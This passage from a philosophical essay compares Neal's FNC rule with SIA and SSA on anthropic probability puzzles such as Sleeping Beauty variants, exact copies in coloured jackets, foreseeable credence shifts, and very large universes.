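Another of Carlsmith's arguments is better, and it is the closest he comes in the posts to reasoning as Neal does. God tosses two coins. If the first lands heads, he creates one person, and the second coin decides whether it is Bob or Alice. If the first lands tails, he creates both. You find that you are Bob. Bob exists in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and the first coin landed heads in only one of those three, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Neal would say the same, because no world contains two Bobs and you have only ruled out the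 outcome without one.

Now suppose you wake up not knowing whether you are Bob or Alice. You would give heads a probability of 1/3 whether you learnt that you were Bob or Alice, so Carlsmith concludes that you should give it 1/3 before you find out. SIA also gives 1/3, even if Bob and Alice are exact copies until they learn their names. In that case, FNC gives 1/2 before you learn your name, because someone with your evidence was certain to exist.

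This gets from FNC's own verdict to the count with one extra premise: if you know that you will have a certain credence whatever you are about to learn, you should have it now. SIA breaks this principle too, as a critic could point out, since Beauty gives heads 1/2 on Sunday while knowing that she will give it 1/3 when she wakes. In her case, though, the number of awakenings after Sunday depends on the coin. When Bob and Alice learn their names, each person before the news is followed by exactly one person after it, so nobody is added or removed. The principle is hard to reject when it is limited to cases like that. Someone who accepts FNC still has to reject it, because FNC lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 when you learn your name, whichever name it is.

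## Where the two rules come apart

FNC and SIA disagree about Bob and Alice because the two are exact copies until they learn their names. Every other disagreement between the rules also depends on exact copies. The copies may be stipulated in a thought experiment, or arise by chance in a large enough universe.

### Ten copies in coloured jackets

In his thesis, Carlsmith criticises Neal's rule with a stricter version of God's coin toss with equal numbers. As before, heads means one red jacket and nine blue ones, and tails means ten red ones, but now the ten people are exact copies except for jacket colour. If you see that your jacket is red, SIA still gives heads a probability of 1/11. Under FNC you stay at 1/2, because somebody would have exactly this evidence however the coin landed.

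Carlsmith says the rules of Joseph Halpern, Christopher Meacham and Neal all give this answer, and he counts it against all of them. The answer looks worse once you consider the other colour. Blue jackets exist only if the coin landed heads, so seeing blue would make you certain of heads. Before you look, then, your credence in heads is 1/2, and you know that looking will either leave it there or raise it to 1. If you think you are equally likely to be any of the ten, you have a 55% chance of seeing red, and your expected credence in heads after looking is 72.5%. Under SIA it is 50%, the same as your credence before you look.

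Carlsmith makes the same objection to SSA with the smallest reference class, which he calls minimal and which always agrees with FNC.

Neal would object to the stipulation. He thinks two awakenings with identical experiences are arguably impossible in principle, and he distrusts thought experiments in which people accept a fantastic assumption and then reason from premises that it makes false. One of his examples is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows a program for conversing in Chinese without understanding the language. If the man had memorised the whole program, he would need perhaps a billion times an ordinary person's speed and memory, so our experience of ordinary people tells us little about what would go on in his head.

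Very small differences between people are enough to bring FNC's answer close to SIA's. Suppose each of the ten also tosses a coin once and remembers the result. FNC's probability for heads in the red-jacket case then falls from 50% to about 33%. If each tosses ten times, it falls to 9.13%, compared with 9.09% under SIA. Real people differ in far more than ten such details.

This reply works less well for minds that run on computers. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, replaces Beauty with an artificial reasoner whose memory the experimenters can remove and replace, and he thinks people may well run such experiments within a few decades. Neal himself considers a simulated mind when he discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one of two boxes only if it expects you to take that box alone. He argues that a sufficiently accurate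 predictor would have to simulate you, that you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation, and that you should therefore take only the one box. He calls the set-up fantastic, but his solution depends on uncertainty about which of two matching observers you are, which FNC leaves out.

Clifton gives a different reply in his comment on *SIA > SSA, part 4*. His urn argument allows exact copies but denies that having more of them is evidence. He admits that 1/2 is a counterintuitive answer in the equal-numbers case, but suggests that it may still be worth accepting. He also says the minimal class avoids many of the problems Carlsmith finds in SSA. For example, a trillion extra people in blue jackets give you no reason to expect the boulder to swerve if they aren't in your reference class. Clifton's reply seems the more serious one because it challenges the idea that you had a one-in-ten chance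 of being the person in red. But anyone who accepts it still has to explain what happens to your credence when copies start to differ.

### Changes of mind you can see coming

In his short post *Anthropics*, Armstrong argues that Neal's rule, FNC, is inconsistent over time. In the simplest version of his case, a fair coin decides whether there is one copy of you (heads) or two (tails). At first the copies have the same evidence, so FNC gives heads 1/2. Then each copy sees an independent random bit, and yours is a zero. This is the earlier model with two epistemic situations, so your credence in heads falls to 2/5.

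Your credence in heads would also have fallen to 2/5 if you had seen a one. So you know in advance that it will be 2/5, but under FNC you should not adopt that credence until you see the bit. Further bits bring your credence closer to 1/3. Under SIA, your credence is 1/3 before the first bit and stays there. Armstrong adds that if the copies forget the early part of the sequence, their credences under FNC move back towards 1/2, so you could make yourself more confident of heads by erasing some of your memories.

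Barlow finds the same fault in a family of rules that he traces to Halpern and Meacham, among others. These rules make your credence depend on information that should be irrelevant, and they violate the law of total probability. Under this law, your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have after learning which of several alternatives is true, weighted by the probability of each alternative. In Armstrong's case, both alternatives lead to a credence of 2/5, so the weighted average must be 2/5 rather than 1/2.

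Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, gives a version in which the number of observers is known. He argues against the Halfer Rule, which handles evidence in the same way as FNC, though he doesn't discuss Neal. The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday and erase her memory in between. They toss two fair coins and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She wakes and sees heads. How likely is it that the two coins landed the same way?

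The obvious answer is 1/2, since one fair coin tells her nothing about another. Under the rule, seeing heads eliminates only the world with two tails, which leaves three equally likely worlds. The coins match in one of them, so her credence is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she had seen tails. If the experimenters then tell her which day it is, two worlds remain and her credence returns to 1/2, whichever day they name. She can foresee this second shift while she is awake, with no memory loss still to come. Thirders stay at 1/2 throughout, because two of the four awakenings on which she sees heads are in the world where both coins landed heads.

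FNC gives 1/3 here only if the awakenings are identical apart from the coin. If they also differ in the usual small ways, Beauty's exact evidence has two chances to occur in the world with two heads and one in each mixed world. The odds are 2:1:1, so the probability that the coins match is 1/2. Armstrong's shift disappears in the same way, because a person who already differs from every other observer in billions of details assigns 1/3 before seeing the next random bit. For human copies, the probability would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 within moments of their first diverging. For copies of a program, an experimenter could prolong the drop for as long as she liked.

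A commenter on Armstrong's post offered another defence, saying that this was only the usual Sleeping Beauty puzzle and that the credences before and after the bit might answer slightly different questions. Another commenter replied that in Sleeping Beauty the amnesia or duplication happens between the two credences, whereas here nothing like that does. The second commenter seems to be right. Neal doubts whether ordinary updating makes sense when memory loss is involved, but Armstrong's copies need not lose any memories.

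The shift could also cost the copies money. Suppose a bookmaker sells every copy a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads, then buys the tickets back for 40 cents each after the copies have seen their bits. A copy who trades at FNC's credences is certain to lose ten cents. In *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, Van Horn argues that betting arguments against Neal's analysis of Sleeping Beauty use the wrong effective payoffs. He would weight each payoff by the number of people who share your evidence and will make the same choice.

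That remedy works here too. Before you see your bit, heads has probability 1/2 with one copy, and tails has probability 1/2 with two, so the weighted odds are 1:2. After you see it, heads has probability 2/5 with one match, and tails has probability 3/5 with an average of 4/3 matches, so the weighted odds are still 1:2. You would value the ticket at 33 cents both times, so the bookmaker can't exploit you. But these are SIA's odds, because the defence counts observers in the stakes instead of in the probabilities.

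SIA also makes you change your mind in ways you can foresee. In one of Carlsmith's cases, you build a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if a boulder rolling toward a puppy swerves away, and then you go into such a room. The chance of a swerve is one in a million. Outside the room, you expect the puppy to die. Inside it, under SIA, you multiply the odds of a swerve by about a trillion and conclude, at odds of a million to one, that the puppy is alive. You could leave yourself a note saying not to believe this, but if the boulder did swerve, the note would mislead a trillion copies.

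FNC only delays this result. While the people in the rooms are exact copies, you continue to expect that the puppy is dead, but once their experiences differ, you become as confident that it lived as you would be under SIA. FNC also produces Armstrong's shift, which is harder to excuse because, as with Bob and Alice, nobody begins or ceases to exist.

### Universes large enough to repeat you

FNC agrees with the Presumptuous Philosopher only when both of her possible universes, one with $10^{12}$ observers and the other with $10^{24}$, are unlikely to contain anyone with your exact evidence. The table shows what happens as $e$, the chance that any one observer has that evidence, increases.

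| $e$ | Expected matches, smaller universe | Expected matches, larger universe | Factor favouring larger, FNC | Factor favouring larger, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{6}$ | about $10^{6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1 | $10^{12}$ | about 1.6 | $10^{12}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{6}$ | $10^{18}$ | 1 | $10^{12}$ |

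Under FNC, extra size stops making a universe more probable once the universe is almost certain to contain a match, so the factor favoring the larger universe can never exceed 1 divided by the chance of a match in the smaller one. SIA has no such limit, and Barlow regards the resulting certainty that the universe is infinite as a serious problem for thirders. He finds that double halfers, who answer 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday, face a milder version of this problem.

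In practice, FNC's limit is too high to restrain the philosopher. On Neal's estimates, the chance that a universe the size of the one we can observe contains someone with your exact memories is about $10^{-29{,}999{,}999{,}958}$, so FNC can favour a larger universe by a factor of up to $10^{29{,}999{,}999{,}958}$. Neal says the preference for an infinite universe is "only" very large, but someone who began with one chance in a trillion trillion that the universe is infinite would still end up practically certain of it. Carlsmith's suggestion that you should be unsure which anthropic rule is right restrains the philosopher more. If she gives SIA 90% credence and SSA 10%, a simple way of combining them might leave her only about 90% confident of the larger universe when the ordinary evidence points to the smaller one.

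Neal questions whether the two theories should start at even odds. Suppose space is a torus in one theory and a sphere with a trillionth of the volume in the other. Neal thinks a prior that cancels the torus's trillionfold advantage is no more arbitrary here than an even one. A supporter of the sphere could also cancel that advantage by adding a trillion similar universes to the theory, which would only make it less elegant.

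Neal finds a more natural limit when theories differ in how densely observers occur. You exist only if no other species colonised Earth first, and you remember no contact with any. Let $p$ be the chance that life develops undisturbed into someone with your memories. If the expected number of species that interfere is proportional to $p$, say $cp$, then the chance that you exist is $p\,e^{-cp}$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. This is highest when $cp = 1$. So FNC favours worlds where life arises more easily, but only until about one other species would be expected to interfere. The same limit applies under SIA.

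FNC's ceiling creates a problem in very large universes. Bostrom's problem of freak observers starts from the fact that in a big enough universe, every possible observation occurs somewhere, if only in a brain that condensed by chance from a cloud of gas. Suppose that on theory A, a certain experiment reads 1 with an error rate of one in a billion, and that on theory B it reads 2 with the same error rate. You run it and get 1. In a vast universe, someone with your exact memories and this reading exists on both theories, so under FNC you learn nothing about which theory is true. Under SIA, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of about a billion, because A implies about a billion times as many people with your evidence. Carlsmith connects this failure of FNC to the red jackets case. In both cases, FNC gives the same result whether many observers have the evidence or only a few do.

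In a smaller universe, FNC handles misleading observations well. Neal thinks that faulty equipment and fraud have probably produced many wrong results on other planets. But you condition on all your memories as well as the reading, and a person with those memories is far more likely to have got this reading if it is correct. FNC stops working only when the universe contains so many people who match you in everything else that some of them will have got the wrong reading. Tomasik points out that FNC itself favours universes of that size. Unless you give them an extraordinarily small prior probability, you will come to believe that you live in one, and FNC will no longer let you learn from experiments.

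The usual remedy is to assume that your observations are typical of some wider group, which is why Bostrom wants a reference class larger than the minimal one. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) agrees that some such assumption seems necessary in large universes, but argues that applying it to all observers leads to solipsism, because it penalises any theory on which many other kinds of observer exist.

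Neal concedes that infinite universes are a problem for FNC. For now, he recommends ignoring infinity, as everyone does in daily life. He doubts that the difference between an extremely large universe and an infinite one could matter to inferences about our own small region, and he expects that the infinity will either disappear from better theories or turn out to have only slight consequences. In a comment on Van Horn's post, he says that any change FNC needs for very large universes should not affect its answer to Sleeping Beauty. He compares the situation to that of physicists in 1850, who knew of puzzles about light but were right to think that solving them wouldn't change which bridges would collapse.

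Dividing your credence equally among indistinguishable observers, as SIA and SSA both do, gives this some support. In a universe vast enough to contain many Beauties with the same experiences, about a third of their awakenings follow heads, so each of them should answer 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/11 for the exact copies in red jackets, if God has run that experiment many times. But dividing credence this way brings back the question of which observer you are, which Neal wanted to avoid. As Tomasik says, it only helps you work out where you are within a given universe. It doesn't help you choose between theories A and B if each describes the whole universe and guarantees that someone has your evidence. SIA can still choose between them if the universe is finite. If it is infinite, both theories imply infinitely many observers with your evidence, and SIA's formula fails too.
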